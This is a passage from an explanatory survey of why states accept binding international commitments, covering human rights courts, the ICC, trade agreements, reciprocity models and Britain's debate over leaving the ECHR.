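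The evidence from Europe is less clear. Hill found the inverted U there too, but the chance of acceptance fell only slightly among the most democratic countries, because so many of them had accepted. None of his five estimates for recent democratisation was distinguishable from zero, and two were negative. Spain, Portugal and Greece all accepted within about five years of returning to democracy. Most of the formerly communist countries also accepted, but many did so after 1994, when the Council of Europe was already moving to make the court compulsory. It is hard to tell from a statistical model which of these countries wanted to lock in democracy and which only wanted to belong to the Council.

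When Hill applied the same models to the Covenant, the pattern mostly disappeared. The Soviet Union, Poland and Hungary had ratified it under communist rule, and El Salvador did so in 1979 under a mostly military junta. This supports his view that Simmons was looking for lock-in in the wrong place. In the Americas, though, the stable democracies that have stayed out of the Inter-American Court include the United States, Canada, Jamaica, the Bahamas and Belize, all of which inherited English common law. Hill controls for this, but there are so few stable democracies with other legal systems that it is hard to separate the effect of stable democracy from that of common law.

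### Is the United States an exception?

Moravcsik's theory expects any established democracy to refuse binding human rights treaties. He therefore thinks people overlook the main reason for American resistance when they explain it, as they usually do, by something peculiar to the United States, such as its power, its federal system or the need for two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Many southern politicians in the 1950s also feared that treaties would threaten racial segregation. But when governments began negotiating the UN Covenant, Britain, the Soviet Union and South Africa joined the United States in opposing compulsory enforcement, while new democracies in Europe, Latin America and Asia wanted it.

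The later American record fits his description. The United States signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977 and has never ratified it. It ratified the Covenant in 1992, but only on conditions that removed most of its domestic effect. It reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as minors. It also declared that the treaty would not by itself create rights that people could enforce in American courts, and it did not join the procedure for individual complaints. Legal segregation had ended decades earlier, so protecting it cannot have been the main reason for these limits.

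But the United States was no longer typical by then. Eleven European governments objected to its reservations, among them Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which had opposed a compulsory court in 1950. Simmons places these four among the nine countries with the highest level of commitment to the Covenant by 2000. Canada, which like the United States has kept out of the Inter-American Court, has allowed individual complaints under the Covenant since 1976. American refusal looked normal for an established democracy in 1950, and it still does in much of the Western Hemisphere, but not in Europe.

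### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court is a harder case for republican liberals, because it can prosecute a member's own soldiers and leaders. Writing soon after the 1998 Rome conference that adopted the court's statute, Moravcsik noted that established democracies had readily set up tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, where their own conduct was not at issue, but that the United States, France and Israel had objected most to a permanent court. All three had recently intervened abroad. He saw this as partial confirmation of his theory.

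That argument looks weaker now. France joined the court in 2000, and by the end of 2001 so had all seven countries he had classed as established democracies in 1950. Britain had supported a strong court even before the Rome conference, although it sent troops abroad more often than most countries.

Beth Simmons, who had found so little lock-in among the UN treaties, offered an explanation with Allison Danner in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010). They sorted countries by whether they had recently had a civil war and how well their institutions held leaders to account. Peaceful countries with good courts joined the ICC readily because they were unlikely ever to face a case. Some countries with recent wars and poor courts also joined readily. Simmons and Danner think these governments wanted to convince their opponents that they would refrain from atrocities,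 and their own courts could not make that promise believable. The reluctant countries, which seem to include Israel, had violent conflicts but respectable courts. They had reason to fear a case and less need of outside help to make a promise believable.

Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin dispute the part about war-torn countries. They found, as Hill also reports, that members had experienced less internal violence before joining than countries that stayed out. They argue that violent dictatorships with weak domestic courts mostly avoid joining, and that most members would have behaved well anyway. Some of the exceptions may have joined to get their enemies prosecuted rather than to restrain themselves. Uganda, for example, joined in 2002 while it was fighting the Lord's Resistance Army, and the following year it asked the court to investigate the rebels.

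Both sides agree that peaceful democracies join easily because they risk little. The court may take a case only if the country concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with it properly, so a state with working courts can usually keep its own cases. Such a state therefore gives up little sovereignty by joining, but that doesn't give it a reason to join.

A likelier reason is that these countries wanted the court to exist for others and could not have it on the terms of 1950. The Rome Statute allows no reservations, and its one temporary exemption, which France used, covered only war crimes. An established democracy had to join more or less fully or publicly stay out, and if most of them had stayed out, there might have been no effective court. Those that would rather have a court that bound everybody than no court therefore had reason to join. Britain had preferred no court to one that bound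 everybody in the late 1940s, but it ratified the statute in October 2001. The United States had wanted the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to control which cases the court could hear. It did not get this and has never joined.

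## What an established democracy gains at home

A government that expects democracy to last gains little from binding its successors, so the lock-in argument cannot explain why Denmark, the Netherlands and eventually Britain accepted the Strasbourg court. These countries may have gained something else at home. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argued in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that international commitments can make even a well-established democracy more democratic.

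Keohane and colleagues argue that participation is only one part of democracy. In their view, an international body might make a country more democratic by helping it restrain powerful lobbies, protect minorities and debate policy on good evidence, even if voters have less direct control. Many critics disagree. The political scientist Robert Dahl, for example, considered international organisations too bureaucratic and too far from ordinary citizens for voters to hold them to account. Keohane and colleagues answer that democracies already keep many decisions away from voters. Central banks set interest rates and courts enforce rights, and polls in rich democracies show that people trust courts, civil servants and armies more than they trust legislatures.

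### Four possible gains

The influence of lobbies is easiest to see in trade policy. A tariff on sugar costs each household a few dollars a year but earns sugar producers a great deal, so the producers lobby and the households don't. The United States Congress used to set tariffs by trading votes between districts, which led to the record tariffs of 1930. Four years later, the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act let the president cut American tariffs in return for cuts abroad. This gave exporters a reason to lobby against protection, because their access to foreign markets now depended on American tariff cuts. It also moved the decision to the president, who answers to voters in every district. Keohane and colleagues think that world trade rules later strengthened these effects, partly by letting impartial judges declare a country's trade barriers illegal.

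Later events have weakened some of this argument. The claim about presidents holds only if they favour freer trade, and Donald Trump used the office to raise tariffs. The United States has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

Minorities may need outside help because a government can often ignore them without losing an election. The main example is the Strasbourg court, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments by 2009 and found for the applicant in 80% of them. That rate is a little misleading because the court rejects most applications before judgment. Keohane and colleagues accept that human rights treaties have the strongest effects in new democracies, so this gain should matter less to an established one.

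International bodies can also improve public debate by supplying information. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, set up in 1988, networks of scientists review the world's climate research, and governments then approve the summaries. A summary is harder to dismiss as one party's propaganda when governments with opposed interests have all agreed to it. Outside views may be most useful in a security crisis, when critics at home go quiet, but that is also when governments are least inclined to listen. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration disregarded both the United Nations weapons inspectors and the democracies that refused to support the war.

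The last gain is a greater capacity to regulate multinational companies and hedge funds. No government can easily do this alone, because these firms can move their business elsewhere. A government that gives up some discretion over its own rules may get a say in the rules that other countries apply. This makes its voters' choices more effective, but only if the other countries keep their commitments.

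### When a commitment harms democracy

After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it associated with terrorism. A committee drew up the list in closed meetings, and the people on it had no chance to see the evidence or answer it. European governments froze the assets of about 450 individuals and institutions. A lower EU court deferred to the Security Council, but the EU's highest court took the opposite view in 2008. Keohane and colleagues treat these sanctions as a clear case of an international body making democracies worse, because it helped governments do what their constitutions would normally forbid.

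They judge a commitment by comparing what happens under it with what domestic institutions would do without it. They expect better results from bodies in which well-functioning democracies predominate, and from those that let campaign groups and other private organisations take part. Small, homogeneous countries may lose more participation than large ones, because their citizens are already closer to the government. An international body would go too far if it repeatedly overruled a well-informed, fairly represented majority that respected rights. This would be "benign technocracy" at best, however good the results.

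They also expect voters to take the same view of delegating an issue at home and abroad. Voters tend to resist giving unelected bodies control over taxes, welfare, health care, education or immigration, so these should stay under national control. Voters are more willing to leave human rights to judges, whether domestic or foreign. This prediction is harder to apply when a human rights case is also an immigration case.

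### Are international bodies any better?

Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, agree that international bodies can make people better off but deny that this makes a country more democratic. Undemocratic governments also sometimes provide good public services. In their view, responding to the popular will is what distinguishes a democracy, so a good policy that comes from outside is not a democratic gain. A country could often get the same policy by reforming itself.

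They also doubt that international bodies resist lobbies better than parliaments do, since a lobby that has captured a government will try to capture the international body as well. They cite research finding that campaign contributions from financial firms influenced how American legislators voted on funding for the International Monetary Fund, and that private lenders affected the conditions the Fund attached to its loans. Governments have used foreign aid to buy votes at the International Whaling Commission. Voters can remove a corrupt politician, but few international officials face election. An international body can also change something only if its goals differ from the national government's, and the larger the difference, the harder people at home will work to obstruct it.

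Gartzke and Naoi object in particular to using the 1934 trade act as evidence. Congress passed it as a domestic law, and it authorised agreements with one country at a time, so it hardly shows what multilateral bodies can do. It also worked by strengthening exporters, who are an organised interest like any other.

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011) point out in their reply, *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, that they never said international bodies always help. They also note that Gartzke and Naoi misquoted them, attacking them for calling representation only one value among several when they had written that about popular participation. Participation and representation can conflict, because a rule that weakens a lobby may reduce participation and still make policy more representative. James Madison, whose theory of factions Keohane and his coauthors follow, worried only about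 groups whose aims conflict with other people's rights or with the community's lasting interests, whereas exporters who want lower tariffs are on the same side as consumers.

The misquotation seriously weakens the first objection. If a democracy should represent everyone, then protecting minorities is part of democracy and not just a good result. The objection about lobbies still stands, and Keohane and colleagues call it the most important point their critics make. They also do not answer the complaint that the 1934 act was domestic. A better example from their original article is the *Cassis de Dijon* case, in which an international court, the European Court of Justice, removed a barrier that protected domestic producers by striking down restrictions on imported liqueur that Germany had defended on health grounds.

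Keohane and colleagues also concede in their reply that governments rarely set up international bodies to improve democracy at home. So even if a commitment has the good effects they describe, these are usually not why a government made it. They dismiss the point that domestic reform might work just as well, because they never claimed that international bodies were the best method. But a government deciding whether to accept a foreign court should care about this, since a domestic court may do the same job with less loss of sovereignty. A better explanation of consent would identify a benefit that leaders can foresee and cannot easily get by acting alone.

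### Trade agreements as an alarm for voters

Staying in office is one such benefit. In the model of Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002), in *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, a leader first sets a tariff, and then the world price of the imported good changes at random. Voters see only the price they pay:

domestic price = world price × (1 + tariff)

Leaders want high tariffs because they collect the revenue or get support from the industries they protect. The typical voter wants a lower tariff, but when prices rise, voters cannot tell whether the leader has favoured a protected industry or the country has had bad luck. They therefore vote to keep the leader only if living standards are above some threshold.

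This rule restrains leaders, but it also punishes some of them for bad luck. Voters cannot fix the problem by raising the threshold, because a leader who is likely to lose anyway may as well impose a prohibitive tariff and collect as much as possible before leaving.

A trade agreement sets a lower tariff and makes violations easier for voters to notice. If a leader breaks the agreement, other members or the organisation that monitors it will complain, and voters are more likely to hear about this than about a change in the tariff schedule. They can then remove leaders who draw complaints and keep those who don't. A leader who complies has fewer favours to hand out but no longer loses office because of a bad economic year. A promise to lower tariffs without an agreement would not have this effect, because the leader could quietly break it.

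The value of this protection depends on how democratic the country is. Let σ be 0 if the leader stays in office whatever voters want and 1 if elections alone decide, and let φ be the chance that voters want to keep the leader. Then

chance of keeping office = σφ + (1 − σ)

If the leader gains G in each period and discounts each later period by a factor of δ, holding office is worth

G ÷ (1 − δ × chance of keeping office)

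Suppose δ is 0.9, φ is 0.8 and G is 1. In a full democracy, office is worth 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. An agreement that lets a complying leader stay for certain would raise that to 10 if G did not change. Even if the agreement reduced G to 0.4, office would be worth 4, so the leader should still sign. For an autocrat with σ at 0.1, office is already worth about 8.5, and the same agreement would lower that to 4.

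Mansfield and colleagues tested the prediction using 223,568 observations from 1951 to 1992, each covering one pair of countries in one year. They looked at preferential trade agreements, in which members lower tariffs for one another. They scored every country from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic, and controlled for factors such as distance, alliances and the size of each economy. The estimates below are for pairs of countries that had no alliance or former colonial tie and were not both members of the world trade system of the time.

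| Pair of countries | Estimated chance of forming an agreement in a given year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.28% |
| Two autocracies | 0.13% |

Two democracies were thus more than four times as likely to form an agreement as two autocracies, or about three times as likely under a different measure of democracy. The result also held when Mansfield and colleagues accounted for communist planned economies, which rarely joined such agreements.

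The evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. A country that joins a bloc of ten counts as making ten new agreements, although it made only one decision. More importantly, the data show which countries sign agreements but not why. They don't measure whether voters noticed complaints from abroad, or whether leaders who kept to agreements stayed in office longer.

The model also assumes that leaders want more protection than voters do, and Mansfield and colleagues say it does not cover the opposite case. Dai (2002) made a related criticism of one of their earlier articles, arguing that whether democracies have lower trade barriers depends on what their decision makers want. In *Replication, Realism, and Robustness*, Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) replied that she had not reproduced their model accurately. The dispute matters less for the model of agreements, which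 does not predict that a democracy acting alone will have low tariffs.

Later researchers have raised a different objection, that some autocrats also face people who can remove them. A ruling party or an army may want to know whether an economic crisis was the ruler's fault. Autocracies have also signed a growing number of treaties that protect foreign investors. The mechanism could still be right, because σ represents how easily dissatisfied people can remove a leader, but elections would then be a poor measure of σ. It also matters who those people are, since generals who own protected factories will not reward a ruler for cutting tariffs.

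### Britain accepts the court

A human rights court also alerts voters when a government breaks its commitments, but it may help honest governments less than a trade agreement does. Most voters lose something when a government protects an inefficient industry, but they may lose nothing when it mistreats a prisoner. In 2005 the Strasbourg court ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners. Six years later, MPs voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. They lost little support over the ruling, and defying it may even have been popular.

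Britain ratified the Convention in 1951 without accepting its optional clauses on individual petition and the court's jurisdiction. By 1960 the other six countries that Moravcsik classed as established democracies had all accepted individual petition. Harold Wilson's Labour government accepted both clauses in January 1966.

By then, acceptance meant giving up less sovereignty. Britain had left Cyprus, Kenya and most of its other colonies, where its emergency powers would have led to the most embarrassing complaints. At first, the acceptance ran for only three years and did not cover its remaining colonies. Ministers also seem to have waited until it was too late for Burmah Oil to complain that Parliament had recently passed a retroactive law cancelling its claim for wartime compensation.

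Britain had so little to lose that even a modest benefit was enough. It had begun to look odd beside its neighbours, and some lawyers in the government, such as the Lord Chancellor, Gerald Gardiner, sincerely believed in international protection of rights. There is little sign that ministers thought British democracy needed correcting.

The bodies that enforced the Convention nevertheless soon found fault with British laws. In 1968 Parliament passed a law in three days restricting the entry of British citizens of Asian origin who were leaving Kenya. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the court, concluded in 1973 that the law was racially discriminatory and that Britain had subjected some of these citizens to degrading treatment. In 1981 the court ruled against the law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland, and Britain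 changed it the next year. In both cases, the people affected had too few votes to make politicians defend them, the situation Keohane and colleagues describe.

The Human Rights Act of 1998 then made the Convention enforceable in British courts. The government defended it mainly on practical grounds. According to its white paper, bringing a case to Strasbourg took about five years and cost £30,000 on average. The Act let British judges deal with complaints first. It also left Parliament in charge at home, since judges may declare a statute incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down. The Act added little foreign authority because the Convention already bound Britain, and a separate treaty reform in 1998 required all members to accept individual petitions and the court's jurisdiction.

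Party politics also played a part. Labour took up the idea in 1993, after losing four elections in a row to governments it could do little to restrain. Similarly, in 1976, while the Conservatives were in opposition, Lord Hailsham warned that Britain was becoming an "elective dictatorship" and called for a bill of rights, but his party did not introduce one after winning in 1979. This looks like a mild form of lock-in, in which each party fears its ordinary rivals. But Labour passed the Act soon after winning its largest majority ever, when it had the least to fear from the Conservatives and the most to lose from judges.

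Northern Ireland gave the British government a stronger reason to make the European Convention on Human Rights enforceable in domestic law. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, which ended most of the violence there, committed Britain to doing so in Northern Ireland. Irish nationalists were a minority with long experience of discrimination, and they had little reason to trust a guarantee that rested only on the goodwill of British politicians. An outside standard therefore gave them more assurance than a purely British bill of rights would have.

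Protecting individuals and minorities thus explains the 1998 decision fairly well, but the shrinking drawbacks of a binding commitment explain the 1966 decision better than any of the four gains do.

### The dispute over migration

The Convention contains little about immigration, and the governments that drafted it did not expect it to determine who could stay in their countries. But in 1989 the Strasbourg court ruled that Britain could not extradite a man to Virginia, where he might spend years on death row, because this would expose him to inhuman treatment. It later applied the same reasoning to deportation, even when a government considers the person dangerous. The right to family life can also prevent a deportation. Voters who were content to leave human rights to judges therefore found that they had also given judges some decisions about immigration.

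In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, including Denmark, Italy, Austria, Belgium and Poland, published a letter complaining that the court had interpreted the Convention too broadly in such cases. Italy, Austria and Belgium had wanted compulsory enforcement in 1950. Republican liberals would expect these three countries' support to weaken as their democracies became more secure, but this does not explain Poland, which had voted out a government hostile to the court less than two years before the letter. In December 2025, Britain and 26 other members signed a similar statement.

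All 46 members of the Council of Europe adopted a declaration on migration in Chișinău, the Moldovan capital, on 15 May 2026. It reaffirms the European Convention on Human Rights but asserts an "undeniable sovereign right" to control the entry and residence of foreigners (Pala 2026, *Council of Europe ministers warn unresolved migration challenges could erode public trust*). It says the threshold for inhuman treatment should stay "high and constant" and should not place unnecessary constraints on expulsions (Anadolu Agency, *Rights groups warn Europe migration declaration could weaken protections*). Supporters say this only clarifies the law, but Judith Sunderland of Human Rights Watch calls it a deliberate attack on the integrity of the European Court of Human Rights.

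The declaration is political and does not bind the judges, but they may still take notice of a text every member has approved. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Council of Europe calls for human rights vision on migration* notes that the declaration also describes the Convention as a "living instrument" that courts should read in light of present-day conditions. Judges have used this idea to extend rights, and governments can now use it to argue for narrower ones.

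Gartzke and Naoi could fairly cite all this as evidence that international bodies are political. One could also argue that elected governments were correcting a court that had gone further than voters ever agreed to. By the test of Keohane and colleagues, though, the declaration is a doubtful improvement, because it makes the court more responsive to majorities at the expense of foreigners facing deportation, most of whom cannot vote in the deporting country's national elections.

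Britain's two main right-wing parties want to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2025, when Reform UK was ahead in the national polls, its leader, Nigel Farage, promised to withdraw from the Convention and repeal the Human Rights Act, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. LiFO's *«Βρετανική ICE» και τέλος στην μόνιμη άδεια παραμονής* describes Reform's plans of February 2026, which include up to 288,000 deportations a year and a law requiring the home secretary to deport people who are in the country illegally.

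The Conservatives also want to leave the ECHR, and their leader, Kemi Badenoch, has tried to stop her party from changing its mind. In November 2026, PoliticsHome's *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* (2026) reported that the party was asking its sitting MPs to sign a pledge. Self's *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* (2026) reported that ten days later she made a similar promise compulsory for every candidate at the next election. She has some reason for concern. Storey's *Tory candidates standing in next general election must pledge to leave ECHR* reports that Lee Anderson, Reform's chairman, claims 25 Conservative MPs had previously criticised the idea of leaving, though his count may be unreliable because he is a political opponent. The governing Labour Party has promised to stay in.

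Most British voters do not seem to want to leave. In a July 2025 poll cited by Reporter.gr, about 58% supported staying. But people choose a party for many reasons, so a government could win an election on other issues and then withdraw.

The Convention would do little to stop it. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2007) note in an earlier version of *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* that international authority is easier to justify because governments can usually withdraw, although doing so may harm their interests. Withdrawal from the Convention takes six months' notice, so a party with a secure majority could complete it in its first year. Northern Ireland is a bigger obstacle. Self (2026) reports in *Chris Bryant* that Bryant, the Northern Ireland secretary, accused Farage and Badenoch of never having read the Good Friday Agreement. Farage has said that Britain could renegotiate the agreement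 but that this would take years. Renegotiation would also need the consent of Ireland, which made its own commitments in return.

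## Reciprocity: when the promises of others pay for one's own

Many governments limit their own conduct because other governments limit theirs, as Britain and Ireland did in the Good Friday Agreement. This can be worthwhile even for a country that is satisfied with its domestic institutions.

Political scientists call this reciprocity, but they have used the word for rather different things. Robert Keohane distinguished two of them in International Organization (1986). Specific reciprocity is an exchange of equivalent value between particular partners. If Canada lowers its tariff on American machinery in return for a lower American tariff on Canadian timber, each country knows what the other owes it. Under diffuse reciprocity, a country deals with a group, nobody tracks exactly who owes what, and norms of obligation matter more. *How to understand international society differently* quotes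 Keohane's description of this as behaving well "in the interests of continuing satisfactory overall results for the group". For example, a country that sends rescue teams after foreign earthquakes is usually not repaying anyone in particular, but it expects help after an earthquake of its own.

Keohane thinks both kinds of reciprocity have drawbacks. Partners in a specific exchange can quarrel over whether they got equal value, and one act of retaliation can provoke another. A group whose members don't track what they owe each other is easier to exploit. World trade rules combine the two. Governments bargain over tariffs item by item, but each must then generally give every other member the terms it gives its most favoured partner.

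### Putting other countries into the calculation

The lock-in argument compares the expected protection from a hostile successor, p × c × L, with the sovereignty cost, S. Reciprocity adds a term:

p × c × L + r × B > S

B is what the government gains when other countries comply, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much their compliance depends on the government's own. These quantities are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real treaty.

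In the earlier example, an established democracy gained 0.25 from lock-in, faced a sovereignty cost of 2 and refused. Suppose that other countries' compliance is worth 10 to it, and that half of this value would disappear if it stayed out. The benefit of joining is now 0.25 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.25, which exceeds the cost, so it should accept, although its own democracy is as safe as before. It should still refuse if r, the share of the value that would disappear, is below 0.175.

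A government can therefore want others to be bound without having a reason to bind itself. Britain was roughly in this position over the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. B was positive, but r was low, because the new democracies wanted a court for their own reasons and did not need British participation to benefit from it.

In a footnote, Moravcsik considers an argument that would make r larger. If established democracies stayed out, the system might weaken, new democracies might collapse, and the established ones would then have dangerous neighbours. He doubts this, because a court's signal in one country does not seem to depend on who else has joined, and because the idea played little part in British or European deliberations.

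Retaliation does not help much either. Denmark could hardly punish Ireland by denying lawyers to poor Danes. Governments can make membership of some other organisation depend on a country's human rights record, as the Council of Europe now does, but this works only if the country values that membership.

The design of a treaty can also change r. Optional clauses keep it low, because a government can stay out while others are still bound. The International Criminal Court's statute let members opt out of little and needed sixty ratifications to come into force, so a government that wanted the court had some reason to ratify.

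In trade and arms control, r is usually higher because governments can take back what they have given. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Two rivals may leave each other's satellites alone because each knows that if it shot one down, the other could do the same. The threat of retaliation, if strong enough, makes a court or police force unnecessary.

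### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed. The same problem can arise when two countries agree to keep their tariffs low. Suppose that one of them gets these payoffs each year:

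| Its own choice | The other keeps tariffs low | The other raises tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tariffs low | R = 3 | 0 |
| Raises tariffs | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the countries deal with each other only once, each does better by raising tariffs, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps tariffs low, and 1 instead of 0 if the other raises them. Both therefore raise tariffs and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping them low.

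This can change if they expect to deal with each other every year. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's payoffs, so that at d = 0.9 a payoff next year is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now. A government has a low d if it is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. Suppose each country cooperates until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then never cooperates again.

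Some cheating is hard to spot, such as a hidden subsidy that has the same effect as a tariff. Let q be the chance, in each round, that the other country discovers it. Cheating for one round then gains T − R. If the other country finds out, the cheater gets P instead of R in every later round. Losing R − P in every round from the next one onwards is worth d(R − P) ÷ (1 − d) today, so cooperation holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

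q × d(R − P) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ T − R

Solving for q gives

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) ÷ [d(R − P)]

The same condition covers a country that plans to keep cheating for as long as it can. If it gets away with cheating this year, it faces the same choice next year, so if cheating once would not leave it better off, cheating repeatedly would not either.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the required q is simply (1 − d) ÷ d:

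| Weight of the next round (d) | Chance of detection needed per round (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| Below 0.5 | No inspection is enough |

Two patient governments can cooperate even if their inspectors miss eight violations out of nine. But if both value next year less than half as much as this one, they cannot cooperate even if inspectors catch every violation, because the gain from cheating exceeds everything they could lose.

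Permanent punishment is harsher than most governments would impose, and a milder response would require a higher q. The model also treats each country as a single selfish player. Joanne Gowa reviewed the best-known book on the subject, Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, in the same issue of *International Organization*. She objected that selfishness and anarchy are less pervasive among real states than in Axelrod's game, and she thought his approach underrated the influence of what happens inside states.

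### When reciprocity works

Reciprocity works only if other countries' conduct matters to a government. If the government does about as well without the agreement (P) as with it (R), it loses little when the others stop cooperating. Human rights treaties mostly don't meet this condition.

Cheating also has to be visible, and soon enough. Fearon measures this by the time it takes to detect a violation and respond to it, rather than by a chance per round. In his model, an agreement holds if

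delay ≤ (1 ÷ discount rate) × ln[(gain from cheating + cost of no agreement) ÷ (gain from cheating − gain from the deal)]

The gains and losses are yearly, and the discount rate is how much less a government values a payoff for each year it has to wait. Suppose the rate is 10%, the gain from cheating is 2 and the loss from having no agreement is 1. If two countries each get 0.5 from a total benefit of 1, neither will cheat as long as the other can respond within just under seven years. If one of them gets only 0.2, it will cheat unless the other can respond within about five years, so a lopsided agreement needs better monitoring. A country that suffers more without an agreement will accept worse terms. If the disadvantaged country would lose 2 instead of 1 without an agreement, its limit rises to eight years.

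Detecting a violation achieves nothing unless somebody responds to it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, cite Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?" on this problem. They also describe how the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty negotiated in Washington after the First World War, and how domestic politics kept it from responding properly to some of those it knew about. Retaliation may also be too expensive, or it may hurt countries that kept the agreement, as when a government answers one country's pollution by polluting more itself.

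Finally, no single act of cheating should bring a gain large enough to outweigh the benefits of continued cooperation. In the example above with d at 0.9, even certain detection will not prevent cheating if the gain exceeds 21. A tariff will rarely bring in that much, but a secret weapons programme might if it let a country win a war before the others could rearm.

| Condition | Trade | Arms control | Human rights |
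|---|---|---|---|
| Others' conduct matters | Yes, because foreign tariffs cost exporters sales | Yes, because foreign weapons are a threat | Seldom directly |
| Cheating is visible | Usually, although subsidies are easier to hide | Depends on verification | Often, because victims complain |
| Others can retaliate and bear the cost | Yes, if their markets are large enough | Yes, by building weapons too | Hardly ever in kind |
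| No single gain ends the game | Nearly always | Not if cheating could win a war | Usually, as far as other states are concerned |

### Why good compliance may mean little

Some legal scholars think this account exaggerates the problem of cheating. Abram and Antonia Chayes, the best known of them, observed that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. On this view, other members should respond with advice, money and better ways of settling disputes, and sanctions may only do damage.

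Downs and colleagues accept the finding about compliance but not what the Chayeses conclude from it. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival that has made no cuts, and is pleased that the orchestras in both make about equally few mistakes. But her own district's orchestras may be playing easier music. Treaties may likewise be easy to comply with, because governments choose what to sign and seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect its members to break.

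They argue that the key factor is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done otherwise. In their illustrative model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they did not cooperate, and a payoff in the next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only up to 37.19%.

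Depth is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required large reductions with little provision for enforcement. They are unsure how deep these treaties were, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. Trade supports their argument better. In the 1990s, governments agreed to open their markets further, and in the same negotiations they made it much harder for a member to block rulings against it.

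So a government may concede little by consenting to a binding treaty. If it was already going to do what the treaty requires, S is close to zero and the government needs neither lock-in nor reciprocity. If this is true of every member, B is also close to zero, because no member has changed its behavior.

### Patience makes bargaining harder

Governments must also agree on terms before they can keep or break them, and the prisoner's dilemma leaves out this bargaining. There are many ways to write a trade or arms treaty, and countries disagree about which is best. Fearon therefore adds an earlier stage to the game, in which each country holds out for the version it prefers until one gives in.

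Suppose two versions are possible. Let g be the difference between them in yearly value to each country, i the yearly discount rate, and m₁ and m₂ what the two countries lose each year without a deal. If they do not settle at once, the expected wait is

g ÷ [i × (1 + m₁ + m₂ − g)]

With g at 1 and both losses at 5, the wait averages one year at a discount rate of 10% and five years at 2%. More patient governments find an agreement easier to enforce, but they may take longer to reach it, because when the terms will last for decades, they have good reason to wait another year for better ones.

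This result depends partly on governments having only two versions to choose from. But governments can usually offer a compromise, and Fearon says bargaining theory gives no clear answer in that case. Negotiators may also be slow for simpler reasons, such as technical complexity or the need to win support at home.

Some evidence suggests that bargaining is often a bigger obstacle than fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne studied the 1978 summit in Bonn, where leaders of rich democracies tried to coordinate their economic policies, and found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the talks. But as Fearon points out, governments that expect an agreement to fail tend not to negotiate seriously. Studies of serious negotiations will therefore miss many of the cases in which fear of cheating mattered most.

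### Paying to break the rules

Even a government that sincerely wants to keep an agreement may find it politically impossible to do so. For example, if steel imports suddenly double and mills close in a region that decides elections, the government will face enormous pressure to raise tariffs. If it does and its partners retaliate permanently, the agreement will collapse over a temporary crisis, even though everyone still wanted it.

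Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that this is why nearly every trade agreement has an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend some of its obligations without breaking the agreement. A member that uses the clause must accept some penalty, and then resumes cooperating with its reputation intact. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules from 1948, the member had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent retaliation.

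The price of using an escape clause must be neither too low nor too high. With the earlier payoffs and d at 0.9, a country that wrecks the agreement loses 18 in future benefits. T is usually 5, so cheating gains only 2 and is not worthwhile. If T rises to 25 in one bad year, cheating gains 22, which is more than 18, so without an escape clause the agreement collapses. If the country can escape for a price of 10, it gains 22 − 10 = 12 and keeps the agreement, which is better for it than complying or cheating. At a price below 2 it would use the clause every year, and at a price above 18 it would cheat outright.

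An escape clause may even help governments reach an agreement. In Fearon's model, negotiators hold out for better terms because they expect to live with them for a long time. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that governments will bargain less stubbornly if they can get temporary relief from terms that turn out badly.

They also point out that governments use escapes more often when they owe no compensation for doing so. Between 1975 and 1990, American industries brought 92 cases under the main US escape-clause law, and 13 industries received import relief. Governments around the world had used anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. These rules allow extra duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, and they require no compensation. The two figures cover different countries and periods, so the comparison is rough.

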